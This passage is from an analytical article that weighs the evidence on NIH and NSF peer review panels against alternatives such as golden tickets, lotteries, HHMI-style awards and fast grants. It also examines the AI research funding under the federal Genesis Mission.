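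That doesn't fully defend the panels, because Fang's figure was 1 percent, not 7. By the same arithmetic, 1 percent implies a correlation of only about 0.19 between scores and citations across all applications. This estimate is rough because it assumes the relationship is the same for weaker proposals. Neither study could test that assumption, because applications that NIH rejects produce no NIH-funded papers to count.

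Citations are also an imperfect measure of good science. The discredited Alzheimer's paper that Kratsios criticizes would count as a success in a study that relies on them. A careful experiment that rules out a popular theory may receive few citations even if it saves other laboratories years of work.

Fang's data may also miss discoveries that take years to be recognized. The data covered papers published within five years of an award and counted their citations through the end of 2013, so a grant from 2008 had about five years to show results. If it led to a discovery that other scientists appreciated only in 2020, it would count as a failure in the data. Kratsios cares most about these slow, unexpected breakthroughs, so the panels' weak predictions of citations neither prove nor disprove his claim that panels miss them.

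### Why panels miss more when money is short

Kratsios says that when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten, the noise in reviewers' scores "begins to drown out the signal". *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) provides a way to calculate the size of this problem, assuming that both scores and true quality follow bell curves.

A moderately accurate panel's scores might have a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of proposals. If that panel reviews 1,000 proposals and the agency can fund 100, the panel will choose about 32 of the best 100. If the agency can fund 300, the panel will choose about 65 of the best 100.

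In the second case, the agency has enough money to fund many excellent proposals that the panel ranked somewhat too low, although the panel is no better at judging proposals.

When the agency can fund only 100 proposals, most of the other 68 awards go to above-average proposals. About 33 go to the next-best 20% of proposals and 19 to the rest of the upper half, but 16 go to proposals of below-average quality. This fits Kratsios's complaint that panels struggle to identify exceptional work.

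The result depends heavily on the panel's accuracy. The table shows what share of the truly best tenth would receive funding under four assumptions.

| Correlation between scores and true quality | One in ten funded | Three in ten funded |
|---|---|---|
| 0, a random draw | 10% | 30% |
| 0.19, the rough estimate from Fang's citation data | 17% | 42% |
| 0.5, the panel in the example | 32% | 65% |
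| 0.78, NIH reviewers if random disagreement were their only error | 54% | 89% |

The last figure comes from the reliability of 0.61 that Erosheva and her coauthors found for three reviewers. If reviewers looked for the right qualities and made only random errors, the correlation between their average score and true quality would be the square root of 0.61, or 0.78. Real panels probably do worse, because reviewers may share mistaken ideas about what makes research valuable. But even a panel with a correlation of 0.78 would miss almost half of the best proposals if it could fund only one in ten.

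Bartoš and Martinková applied their method to the same NIH sample, assuming that the agency funded 18 percent of applications. They estimate that about 40 percent of awards went to applications outside the true top 18 percent. The estimate is a minimum because it assumes that reviewers judged the right qualities. Most of these mistakes should involve proposals close to the cutoff, where funding one instead of another makes little difference.

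The bell curve may understate the harm these errors do. If a handful of breakthroughs account for most of the value of science, losing one does far more harm than funding several mediocre projects. But when money is tight, a panel with a correlation of 0.5 still finds more than three times as many of the best proposals as a random draw, so noisy scores are a poor reason to ignore reviewers altogether.

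### Novel proposals

Random errors hurt conventional and unusual proposals alike. Kratsios also claims that panels systematically choose "the least divisive ideas rather than the most promising".

In an experiment at a leading American research university, the organizers ran a grant competition, randomly assigned reviewers to proposals and collected 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

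The finding about expertise is more secure than the one about novelty because the study assigned reviewers to proposals at random. Random assignment does not rule out other differences between novel proposals and the rest. The most novel ones may also have been less developed or harder to carry out, in which case some of the penalty was deserved. The study covered a single competition at one university, so the size of any penalty at NIH or NSF could be quite different.

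Panel discussion could hurt a proposal that divides reviewers. Erosheva and her coauthors cite earlier research in which scores tended to move toward the worst initial score after discussion. On NIH's scale, where 1 is exceptional and 9 is poor, initial scores of 1, 2 and 6 would be more likely to move toward the 6 than the 1. This could cost a brilliant idea its funding because one reviewer disliked it, but it could also happen because that reviewer had found a serious error and convinced the others.

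Forscher and colleagues found another way panels could favor conventional choices. Reviewers were especially inconsistent about a proposal's innovation and significance. A panel would need at least 17 reviewers to judge significance with a reliability of 0.5. Reviewers agreed more about the investigator, possibly because counting someone's papers and past grants is easier than deciding whether a new idea is important. When reviewers' opinions of the idea mostly cancel out, the applicant's reputation may have more influence on the average score, which would favor established scientists even if no reviewer disliked novelty.

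Li and Agha's results count against the strongest version of Kratsios's claim. The grants that panels rated highest produced more high-impact papers and patents than the others, which would be unlikely if panels mainly rewarded safe, unremarkable work. But a high-impact paper isn't necessarily an unusual one, and the study covered only funded proposals, so an idea too strange to get past any panel would not appear in the data.

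The evidence justifies testing whether NIH and NSF panels penalize novelty, but it doesn't yet show how many good ideas they reject for being novel. To find out, an agency would have to fund some unusual proposals that its panels had rejected and track the results for many years.

### How long review takes

Kratsios writes that a scientist who applies to NIH in February will be lucky to get an answer by the end of the year. That wait covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from the peer review panel.

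According to Vanderbilt's calendar for NIH fellowships, the panel meets about two to four months after the application deadline, and some of that time goes to checking and assigning applications. The applicant then waits roughly another two to five months for the advisory council's review, NIH's final decision and the start of the fellowship.

Abolishing its panels, even if Congress allowed it, would therefore save NIH at most two to four months on this schedule. NIH could probably save some time by holding council meetings more often, without changing who judges the science. NSF has no such council, so its panels and program officers probably account for more of the wait.

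Making panels more accurate could make them slower. NIH had a backlog of 32,000 applications after the 2025 shutdown. Reviewing them would take about 96,000 reviews with three reviewers per application, or 384,000 with the 12 that Forscher and colleagues say are necessary for a reliability of 0.5. NIH would have to recruit many more scientists or ask the same ones to do four times as many reviews.

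An agency could review proposals faster by using fewer reviewers, as Kratsios proposes for fast grants, but averaging fewer scores would make the ratings less reliable. In the NIH sample, going from three reviewers to one would lower reliability from 0.61 to 0.34. That loss may be acceptable for a small award, but it is harder to justify for a five-year grant.

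## Whether the alternatives pick better

Each method Kratsios favors needs its own evidence, because the weak record of panels does not show that another method picks better. Most have little. Reviewers who misjudge proposals on a panel can also misjudge them when using a golden ticket, and a program manager deciding alone can be wrong too. The best study concerns long, flexible funding for individual scientists, but it mainly tests what scientists do once they have the money and provides much less evidence about how to choose them.

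### Funding people instead of projects

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and unanimously disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH awarded the grant and strongly recommended that he drop the third project, but he put almost all his effort into it. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

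Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story and then ask whether different funding terms would lead more scientists to take risks like Capecchi's. Their study, published in a journal in 2011, is the source of Kratsios's claim about the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). HHMI appointed its investigators for five years and usually renewed them at least once. The first renewal was lenient, and investigators who lost their appointment still got two years of money while they looked for other support. An ordinary NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project.

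According to a blog post by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the researchers studied the work, through 2006, of 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared this group with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held an NIH award for highly promising projects.

HHMI had not chosen its investigators at random, so Azoulay and his coauthors gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists on the factors HHMI considers. They then compared how much each group changed. If HHMI scientists went from two highly cited papers a year to five, while similar scientists went from two to three, the estimated effect would be (5 − 2) − (3 − 2), or two extra highly cited papers a year.

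HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than the prize winners did, and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also had 35 percent more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited work before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the flops as a sign of riskier research.

The extra flops are not strong evidence of greater risk-taking, because someone who publishes 39 percent more papers will have about 39 percent more flops at the same level of risk. By a rough calculation, the share of papers that flopped stayed about the same (1.35/1.39, or 0.97), while the share that reached the top 1 percent rose by about two fifths (1.96/1.39, or 1.41). If HHMI had just picked scientists all of whose work was about to improve, the share of flops should have fallen. The HHMI scientists also took up newer topics, and a wider range of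 journals cited them.

Selection could still explain part of the gap, because weighting can adjust only for what the researchers measured. Research institutions nominate candidates to HHMI, and the people who choose among them may notice promise that a list of papers and prizes doesn't show.

Money could explain another part of the difference in output. By Kratsios's figures, an HHMI award pays about $1.4 million a year, nearly six times as much as a typical R01. The funding gap in the study was probably different, because those amounts are recent and a successful NIH scientist may hold several grants. But if HHMI scientists had even three times as much money as the comparison group, they produced fewer top papers per dollar.

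Azoulay and his coauthors list larger budgets, HHMI's prestige, and help from talented colleagues and trainees as possible explanations. Extra money could easily account for more papers. It is less likely to account for the move to new topics, which is the best reason to think the terms of the award mattered. To separate the effect of the terms from that of the money, a funder could take applicants it rates equally, give them all the same annual budget, and randomly assign each a long, flexible award or an ordinary grant.

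Kratsios also says that the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which NIH modeled on HHMI, "shows comparable results". His source is NIH's own account of the program, a 2014 article in Science by Francis Collins, who was then the agency's director, and colleagues. NIH chooses Pioneer winners for their exceptional promise, so any comparison with ordinary grant holders has the same selection problem as the HHMI study.

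Some separate evidence suggests that ordinary renewals discourage scientists from changing direction. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Azoulay and Greenblatt that NIH reviewers appear to penalize scientists who do so. A scientist with a longer award would face that penalty less often.

None of this supports abandoning panels. HHMI itself uses a panel of eminent scientists to decide on renewals, and the review takes six weeks. HHMI asks for a short research plan and the scientist's five best papers from the past five years. A federal agency could copy this process and still let outside scientists decide whom to fund.

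An older private program challenges peer review more directly. British Petroleum's Venture Research ran from 1980 to 1993 and supported 37 groups, of which all but possibly one had failed peer review elsewhere. *Innovative Science* (Mattick and Ray, 2015), a letter to The Times, credits the program with at least 14 major discoveries. But Ray had been its deputy director, and another signatory had led it. The signatories don't say who decided which discoveries were major, or how similar groups did without BP's money.

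### Forty Nobel prizes

Kratsios writes that the results of NSF's graduate fellowships "speak for themselves", citing more than forty former fellows who have won Nobel prizes. Even if the count is right, it shows very little about the fellowship.

NSF plans to award 1,500 new fellowships in fiscal year 2027, according to its budget request. If it had averaged 1,000 a year since 1952, there would be more than 70,000 former fellows, and about one in 1,800 would have a Nobel prize. That is far above the rate for the general population, but NSF picks some of the strongest science students in the country. Many of them would have gone to the same universities and worked with the same supervisors with other funding.

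A useful comparison would follow students who narrowly missed a fellowship. If ten of 18,000 such students had won Nobel prizes, their rate would also be one in 1,800, and the forty laureates would be no evidence that the fellowship helped. If only two had won, the fellowship would look much more valuable, although luck could explain some of the difference with numbers this small. Nobel prizes also come decades after graduate school, so the count mostly reflects fellowships from long ago.

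The count is an especially odd argument for replacing panels, because NSF uses panels to choose the fellows. Kratsios and Vought propose tracking both winners and near misses, which would produce much better evidence. The tracking could use common outcomes, such as whether a student finishes a doctorate or later runs a laboratory.

### Golden tickets in Denmark

The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used golden tickets since 2017 in a program for unorthodox ideas. The program offers up to 2 million kroner (roughly $300,000) for up to two years, with a decision after about six months, according to the foundation's *Villum Experiment* page. According to its *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of a 21-person panel rate each anonymous proposal, and every member may cast one "decisive vote". The foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one.

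Reviewers do use these votes, which accounted for 31 percent of the grants in one round, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a review of research on funding methods. A third of the grants in the anonymous scheme went to scientists under 40. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many applicants were under 40. Villum also combines tickets with anonymous applications, so its figures can't separate their effects on younger scientists. In a pilot that hid applicants' identities, NSF funded proposals it would otherwise have rejected.

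It is also unclear how many of Villum's ticketed proposals would have won anyway. In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani distinguishes tickets used before reviewers know their colleagues' opinions from those used during or after a discussion. An early ticket reflects the reviewer's own judgment but may be wasted on a proposal that everyone likes. A reviewer with a late ticket can avoid that waste but may lose the nerve to back a proposal the rest of the panel has just criticized. Villum's reviewers do not deliberate (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*), so its tickets probably resemble the early kind.

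Nobody has yet shown that the tickets led to better science. Wang reports that the main published study of Villum's decisive votes used interviews and surveys to learn how grantees thought about risk. *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, from Aarhus University, examines what grantees felt the award's conditions allowed them to do. Such work can show that scientists felt freer, which matters, but it cannot show that reviewers chose well. Villum Fonden warned that it would take "some years" to find out whether the program produces new ideas.

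There is even less evidence from the United States. Feliciani found no public reports on NSF's progress with tickets as of October 2025. In its 2027 budget request, NSF describes a trial of tickets as future work for its metascience unit.

### A test on rejected conference papers

Wang examined the idea without waiting for a funder. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, publishes reviewers' scores for rejected as well as accepted papers. Wang took 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024 and used their later citations to judge which ones should have had a second chance.

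Each rule in the test picked rejected papers, equal to 10 percent of the number accepted that year. One rule took the papers with the highest average scores, and another took those with the highest single score. A third took those with the largest gap between their top two scores, adjusted for average score and number of reviewers, to find papers with a lone enthusiast. The last took papers whose scores were most spread out, in either direction. The table compares each rule with a random draw, using citation percentiles, which rank a paper from 0 to 100 among that year's submissions.

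| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a random draw, in percentile points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Lone enthusiast | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing papers that only one reviewer was enthusiastic about worked no better than choosing papers at random. Wang concludes that tests of golden tickets should compare them with the simpler policy of funding the panel's runners-up.

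That is good advice, but the table supports tickets more than Wang's title suggests. Picking papers by their highest single score did almost as well as using the average, and slightly better when Wang included withdrawn papers. A reviewer who uses a ticket before the discussion would back a personal favorite, which is closer to the highest-score rule, while waiting to see which favorites the panel rejects is closer to the lone-enthusiast rule. Villum's version may therefore work better than one in which reviewers hold their tickets until after the discussion.

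Most of the highest score's advantage disappeared once Wang accounted for the average, so one reviewer's enthusiasm added little information to the panel's combined score. Wang also paired papers with identical averages, where at least one reviewer had scored one paper above the acceptance line and none had done so for the other. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the citation difference was 0.2 percentile points, well within the margin of error.

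The test has serious limits. Wang could not find citation records for three in ten of the rejected papers. The reviewers judged finished work in one fast-moving field, not plans for future research, and none had a real ticket to use. Average citations are also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, which are the main reason for having tickets. If one ticket in fifty led to a major discovery and the other forty-nine did slightly worse than average, the policy could do badly on this test and still be worth the money.

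There would be plenty of proposals to use tickets on. In one set of Swiss grant applications that Wang cites, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line. NIH has also funded runners-up before. When the 2009 economic stimulus gave it extra money, its heart, lung and blood institute funded 165 grants that would normally have missed the cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met the cutoff.

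### What quick decisions cost

Kratsios admires the 48-hour decisions of Fast Grants, a private program that began in 2020 to fund research on Covid-19. He says it made them "without any significant sacrifice to scientific quality". His main source is *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, by Patrick Collison and the program's other organizers.

They surveyed the scientists they had funded, and 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant. Another 32 percent said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. Those months could matter a great deal during a pandemic, and researchers are well placed to say when the money reached them.

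The survey can't support Kratsios's claim about quality. Recipients have reason to praise a program that funded them quickly, and some may have found another funder if it had turned them down. The organizers would also need to know what happened to the applicants they rejected. If those scientists did equally good work with other funding, the fast reviewers may have chosen no better than chance. The emergency probably helped too, since the program had an obvious goal and many established laboratories were ready to switch to it.

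Agencies could learn a lot about fast grants without waiting to see what the research discovers. NSF could send the same 500 short proposals through a fast review and a normal panel, then fund the top choices from each. Within a year, it would know how long each method took and how much their choices overlapped. If the choices were mostly the same, there would be little reason to make applicants wait for the panel.

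In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Congress established a pilot at NSF to assess whether grants with brief project descriptions and internal review would work for urgent, fast-changing topics.

### Program managers who choose

The best evidence on giving officials more discretion comes from ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA. In a 2024 paper that Wang summarizes, Goldstein and Kearney studied how its program directors use outside reviews. The directors tended to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed on or described as creative. In the short term, the resulting projects performed about as well as the rest.

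This suggests that a capable official can depart from the average score without wasting money. It need not conflict with the conference study, where disagreement between reviewers predicted little, because the program directors could read the reviewers' reasons instead of following a formula. They might decide that one objection was fatal while another merely reflected a dislike of unfamiliar methods.

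Short-term performance is a poor guide to whether a project will transform its field, and finding no clear loss does not show that there was a gain. Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what the proposals that ARPA-E rejected would have achieved. Directors at an energy agency pursue practical technical goals, so their success may not carry over to an NSF official choosing among proposals in pure mathematics.

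As evidence for DARPA's model, Kratsios relies on famous successes, including GPS, the internet and stealth aircraft. These show that the model can produce important technology, but the list leaves out the programs that failed, and no panel had the same money and problems for comparison. DARPA also serves a military that can buy what its researchers invent, a benefit few university scientists have. Kratsios's suggested experiment with program managers' discretion would provide much of the missing evidence, if the Defense Department assigned the extra discretion at random rather than only to the managers it already trusted most.

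### Prizes, regranting and research organizations

Kratsios's evidence for prizes consists of well-chosen examples. If teams in the $10 million spaceflight contest spent a total of $200 million, they spent $20 for every dollar of the prize. This ratio measures how much money the prize attracted but doesn't measure what that money achieved. Some teams might have built spacecraft anyway, and several probably paid to solve the same problems separately.

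The Herculaneum contest is a better argument for opening a problem to outsiders, because an ordinary grant competition probably would not have found the three students who read the scrolls. But lists of examples rarely include contests that nobody won. An agency could test prizes by choosing twenty technical problems, randomly assigning ten to prizes and ten to grants, then comparing how many problems were solved under each method and how much everyone spent.

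Regranting has even less evidence to support it. Kratsios notes that private intermediaries already regrant donors' money, but he cites no measured results. A simple test would be to give the same sum to a group of scientists to regrant and to an ordinary program in the same field. Evaluators would need to track how the research turned out and how many recipients had earlier ties to the person who funded them.

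The evidence on focused research organizations comes from a few young institutions and the technical achievements that Correa describes. These organizations mostly produce data and tools, so counting their papers would undervalue them. NSF could ask how many outside laboratories use what an X-Lab makes, and what it would have cost to get the same thing another way. The second question is harder, but NSF could get a partial answer by funding two teams on the same problem, one in an X-Lab and the other at a university. It would need to repeat this for several problems before drawing conclusions.

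### Lotteries and distributed review

Partial lotteries have a longer record than most of the methods Kratsios promotes, but he mentions them only in passing when describing Britain's metascience unit. They are based on the idea that reviewers can spot weak proposals but struggle to rank good ones. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59 percent of 620 successful applications would sometimes have failed with different reviewers. If luck already decides many awards near the cutoff, an open lottery would at least give those applicants equal odds.

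The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tried a partial lottery in a program for daring ideas. *To fund or not to fund?* describes how a jury rejected weak proposals from an anonymous shortlist, then picked its favorites. The remaining proposals went into a lottery overseen by the foundation's legal officer.

The lottery winners did as well as the jury's favorites on standard measures such as publications and patent applications, according to *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*. The recipients also included more women and early-career researchers than before. The similar performance fits the evidence that panels have trouble ranking good proposals. Reviewers may still be useful, since the jury had already removed the weak proposals, and counting papers and patents could miss a difference in the most important discoveries.

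New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which are small grants for risky ideas. According to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020), this was the first government scheme in the world to award research money at random. Only a quarter of the applicants surveyed for the paper thought a lottery inappropriate for these grants. Fewer supported lotteries for other types of grant, and applicants who had won money were more supportive of lotteries. The survey shows that applicants can accept a lottery, but not that a lottery selects better research.

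A German funder of innovation in university teaching moved the lottery to the beginning. Applicants submitted a short expression of interest, and a draw limited how many proposals went on to review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* also found that this scheme had a lower estimated economic cost, because fewer full proposals had to be written and reviewed. If 1,000 people apply and the draw admits 200, the other 800 never have to write one. But the best idea has the same 20 percent chance as the worst of getting past the draw, so this version suits programs where applications take a lot of work to prepare and the awards are small.

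In distributed review, applicants do the reviewing, which mainly addresses a shortage of reviewers. The Volkswagen Foundation tested it alongside a normal panel in its 2024 competition for the humanities and social sciences, and promised to fund the proposals that either method selected. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* explains that independent researchers evaluated the trial. NSF could copy this design, which is better than most because funding both groups of winners lets researchers later compare projects that only the panel chose with those that only the applicants chose.

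### What a decisive trial would look like

Kratsios's proposed NIH trial would randomly assign golden tickets to study sections. Random assignment would remove the selection problem that weakens the HHMI study, but the trial as he describes it could easily miss a real benefit.

The difficulty is that tickets would change only a few awards. Suppose they decided one grant in ten, and each of those grants ended up 10 percentile points higher in citations than the one it displaced. That would be an excellent result, but the average for all grants in the ticket sections would rise by just one point. To detect a difference between two averages, a trial needs roughly this many grants in each group:

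grants per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

In Wang's conference data, the standard deviation was about 26 percentile points. If NIH grants vary as much, the trial would need about 11,000 grants in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a one-point rise, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

NIH would do better to compare the ticket grants directly with the panel's runners-up. Each time it funded a proposal because of a ticket, it would also fund the highest-rated unfunded proposal with a similar budget. It could add a third proposal, drawn by lot from the other good ones. The table shows how many grants each comparison would need.

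| Comparison | Difference to detect | Grants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All grants in sections with and without tickets, by average citation percentile | 1 point | about 11,000 |
| Ticket grants and runners-up, by average citation percentile | 5 points | about 430 |
| Ticket grants and runners-up, by average citation percentile | 10 points | about 110 |
| Ticket grants and runners-up, by share that produce a breakthrough | 10% instead of 5% | about 430 |
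| Ticket grants and runners-up, by share that produce a breakthrough | 2% instead of 1% | about 2,300 |

Even the better design would be slow. Feliciani expects a golden-ticket trial to take many years because few tickets will change an outcome, and sees no way around this. Suppose 50 study sections each had one ticket per meeting and met three times a year. They would use at most 150 tickets a year, and only 100 would be informative if a third went to proposals that would have won anyway. Collecting 430 informative tickets would take more than four years. If NIH began in 2027, it would award the last of those grants in 2031. Five-year projects would then end in 2036, and counting five years of citations would take until 2041. If only one grant in a hundred produced a breakthrough, collecting enough informative tickets would alone take 23 years.

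The cost is more manageable. The trial would award about $1.6 billion, through three groups of 430 grants that each pay $250,000 a year for five years. That is less than 1 percent of what NIH would spend on research over the life of the awards at its 2025 level, and all of it would still fund research that reviewers had judged good.

NIH should still randomize which study sections get tickets, because tickets may change how people behave. A reviewer with a ticket might argue less for a favorite or score rival proposals more harshly. Applicants could bias the comparison, since NIH lets them request a study section and those with unusual ideas might request one with tickets. The agency could prevent that by drawing lots after the application deadline. It would then learn less about whether tickets encourage bolder applications, so it might announce the ticket sections before the deadline in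 some rounds and after it in others.

Within a year, NIH would know whether reviewers used their tickets, and whether they did so for proposals that would otherwise have been rejected. Feliciani counts both as signs of success, along with two others: the winning projects have a distinct profile, and reviewers value the option. These early checks are sensible because NIH could stop the trial if reviewers left most tickets unused, rather than wait fifteen years.

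Kratsios would measure novelty alongside citations, but it belongs with these early checks. Reviewers would use tickets to pick unusual proposals, so finding that the chosen projects were unusual would show only that the tickets had worked as intended. Citations are more informative, but the trial's results should include the share of projects at the very top and the very bottom as well as the average because, as Wang points out, finding no difference in the average doesn't rule out one at the extremes.

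The most convincing measure would be expert judgment after about ten years. Scientists from outside NIH could compare the best result from each project without knowing how the agency had chosen the project. They should also check whether other laboratories had reproduced the result, so that a famous but false finding would not count as a success. NIH would need to publish these measures, and how large a difference it considers worthwhile, before anyone saw the results.

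Villum Fonden could provide an earlier, rougher answer because it already has years of real ticket decisions. If 21 reviewers took part in every round from 2017 to 2025 and each used one ticket per round, there would be 189 ticketed proposals. Comparing these with the same number of ordinary winners could reveal a difference of about eight percentile points or more, though the latest grants are too recent to judge.

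Agencies have not always welcomed research on their own methods. In 1995 two psychologists on an NIH committee, Hal Arkes and Robyn Dawes, found that reviewers were more consistent when they rated each criterion separately instead of giving a single overall score. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that NIH officials' response was "intensely negative". Stone promises that NSF's new Office of Metascience will be "scaling what works and retiring what does not". Outsiders could hold NSF to that promise if the agency stated before each trial which result would lead it to drop the method.

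## What the plan does with AI, and whether it would speed up science

In their memo, Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to pay for research that uses AI. They never tell an agency to let AI score or choose grant applications, though the July headlines about federal money moving "toward AI" could be read that way. They treat AI as a research instrument, like a telescope, and want agencies to pay for it along with the data, computing and laboratories it needs. Kratsios comes closest to letting AI decide what to fund in his report, where he suggests that software for checking published papers could later be used to judge which machine-generated hypotheses deserve an experiment.

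The memo also asks agencies to fund projects that have a clear reason to use AI, pass over those that add it for small gains, and favor work that companies are unlikely to pay for. The last condition is sensible because, by Kratsios's figures, American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025, about twice what the federal government spends on all research and development.

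### The Genesis Mission

Most of the plan's AI work is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to build the American Science and Security Platform, a system that links government supercomputers, AI models, scientific instruments and datasets. The department's 17 national laboratories, which employ roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, supply much of the equipment. Researchers who win Genesis awards can use the platform's computers, AI models from companies, and software for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

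The order also told the department to name at least 20 problems of national importance. The department published a list of 26 on 12 February, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026). Kratsios says the problems best suited to today's AI have a huge number of possible answers, plenty of structured data and a clear way to measure success. Predicting protein shapes had all three. Each protein could fold in a vast number of ways, crystallographers had spent decades recording real shapes, and a regular contest let researchers test their predictions.

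On 22 July the Department of Energy selected the first 278 Genesis Mission projects. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had received more than 5,000 applications, so about one in 18 succeeded. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (Department of Energy, 2026) says the projects were chosen through "a rigorous merit review process". The administration's main AI program therefore relied on conventional review in the conditions under which Kratsios thinks it works badly. If the reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the reviewers would have picked only about a quarter of the best 278 proposals.

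Money can move toward AI without moving away from universities, which lead 168 of the projects. National laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four.

In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes one project, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, to build a detailed simulation of an experimental fusion machine. In another, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to give AI models more training data. Although the projects are much the same kind as before, the department now writes "Super Intelligence" where it wrote "AI" in July, and NSF has adopted the phrase too.

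### Where the Genesis money comes from

The program had no defined budget when it began, according to Scientific American. Its funding is still hard to track because the announcements mix several kinds of money.

| Source and date | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, December 2025 | $320 million | AI projects, largely at national laboratories |
| Federal agencies, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies |
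| Energy Department, July 2026 | More than $250 million | Research awards, from its own budget |
| Partner organizations, July 2026 | More than $800 million | Pledges that may include free computing |
| Energy Department, October 2026 | $159 million | 12 larger research awards |
| Eleven companies, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Computing credits and AI tools |

The 278 projects get far less than the $5 billion that Stan's summary describes as funding them. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the Energy Department put over $250 million toward its research awards. The largest award is $60 million for a nuclear energy project. If the $250 million covers all 278 projects, the other 277 will average around $700,000 each.

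Much of the $5 billion may be money that agencies would have spent anyway. An agency can reach its figure partly by relabeling existing AI research. The Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and planned a further $1.3 billion. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* lists more than $1.2 billion "aligned to these challenge areas", all of which the agency had already committed in 2026 or planned for 2027. If the White House included both agencies' figures in full, they would make up over half of the total.

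Host (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that companies contribute in the hope of future revenue. Google's share of the July pledges was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for a model. A laboratory that builds its software around one company's model could find it expensive to switch once the free credits run out.

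Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs Genesis, has spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the program (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Asad Ramzanali, OSTP's chief of staff under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of a larger federal research portfolio and cannot replace other agencies' work.

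It is too early to judge the program by its discoveries. The department still had to negotiate terms with the teams it selected in July, and most have had only a few months to work. Gil said in October that the teams receiving larger awards "have already demonstrated what is possible", but the department's descriptions of their projects are mostly about what the teams plan to do.

### Models, data and automated laboratories

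Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to fund scientific foundation models, which are large AI models that many researchers can adapt to their own problems. For example, a model trained on thousands of plasma simulations might help one team design a fusion reactor and another study the sun. Kratsios and Vought want the government to build these models as shared assets because no single laboratory can assemble the data and computing. The Energy Department began in December 2025 with $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory, which is working on such models with industry and other laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

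The memo's request for data is less glamorous but may prove more valuable. Scientists routinely discard records of failed experiments and laboratory procedures because nobody pays them to organize them. Suppose a chemist tries 100 recipes for a new material and publishes only the three that work. An AI model trained on her paper has no data on the 97 failures, so it cannot learn what made the three succeed. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to reward researchers for sharing such records and to pay for ambitious new datasets. Government is well suited to fund this work because everyone benefits from public data and no company can easily charge for it. The protein models Kratsios admires depended on this sort of shared archive.

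In an automated laboratory, an AI system proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one. Kratsios says this could cut the time it takes to bring a new material from the laboratory into use from around 20 years to around two. That seems optimistic, because much of that time comes after the discovery, when companies test the material and learn to manufacture it. The Energy Department has invested in 14 projects on robotics and automated experiments, and NSF is putting an initial $380 million into laboratories that scientists can program remotely.

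One obstacle is that instruments from different manufacturers often use proprietary data formats, and scientists can spend months getting two machines to exchange data. The memo tells agencies to use their purchasing power to demand open formats, which would also help laboratories that don't use AI.

Kratsios cites the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as an example of an automated laboratory, but its reported discoveries are disputed. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They argued that the automated analysis had misidentified most of what the robots made, and that the rest were already known.

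### Checking results by machine

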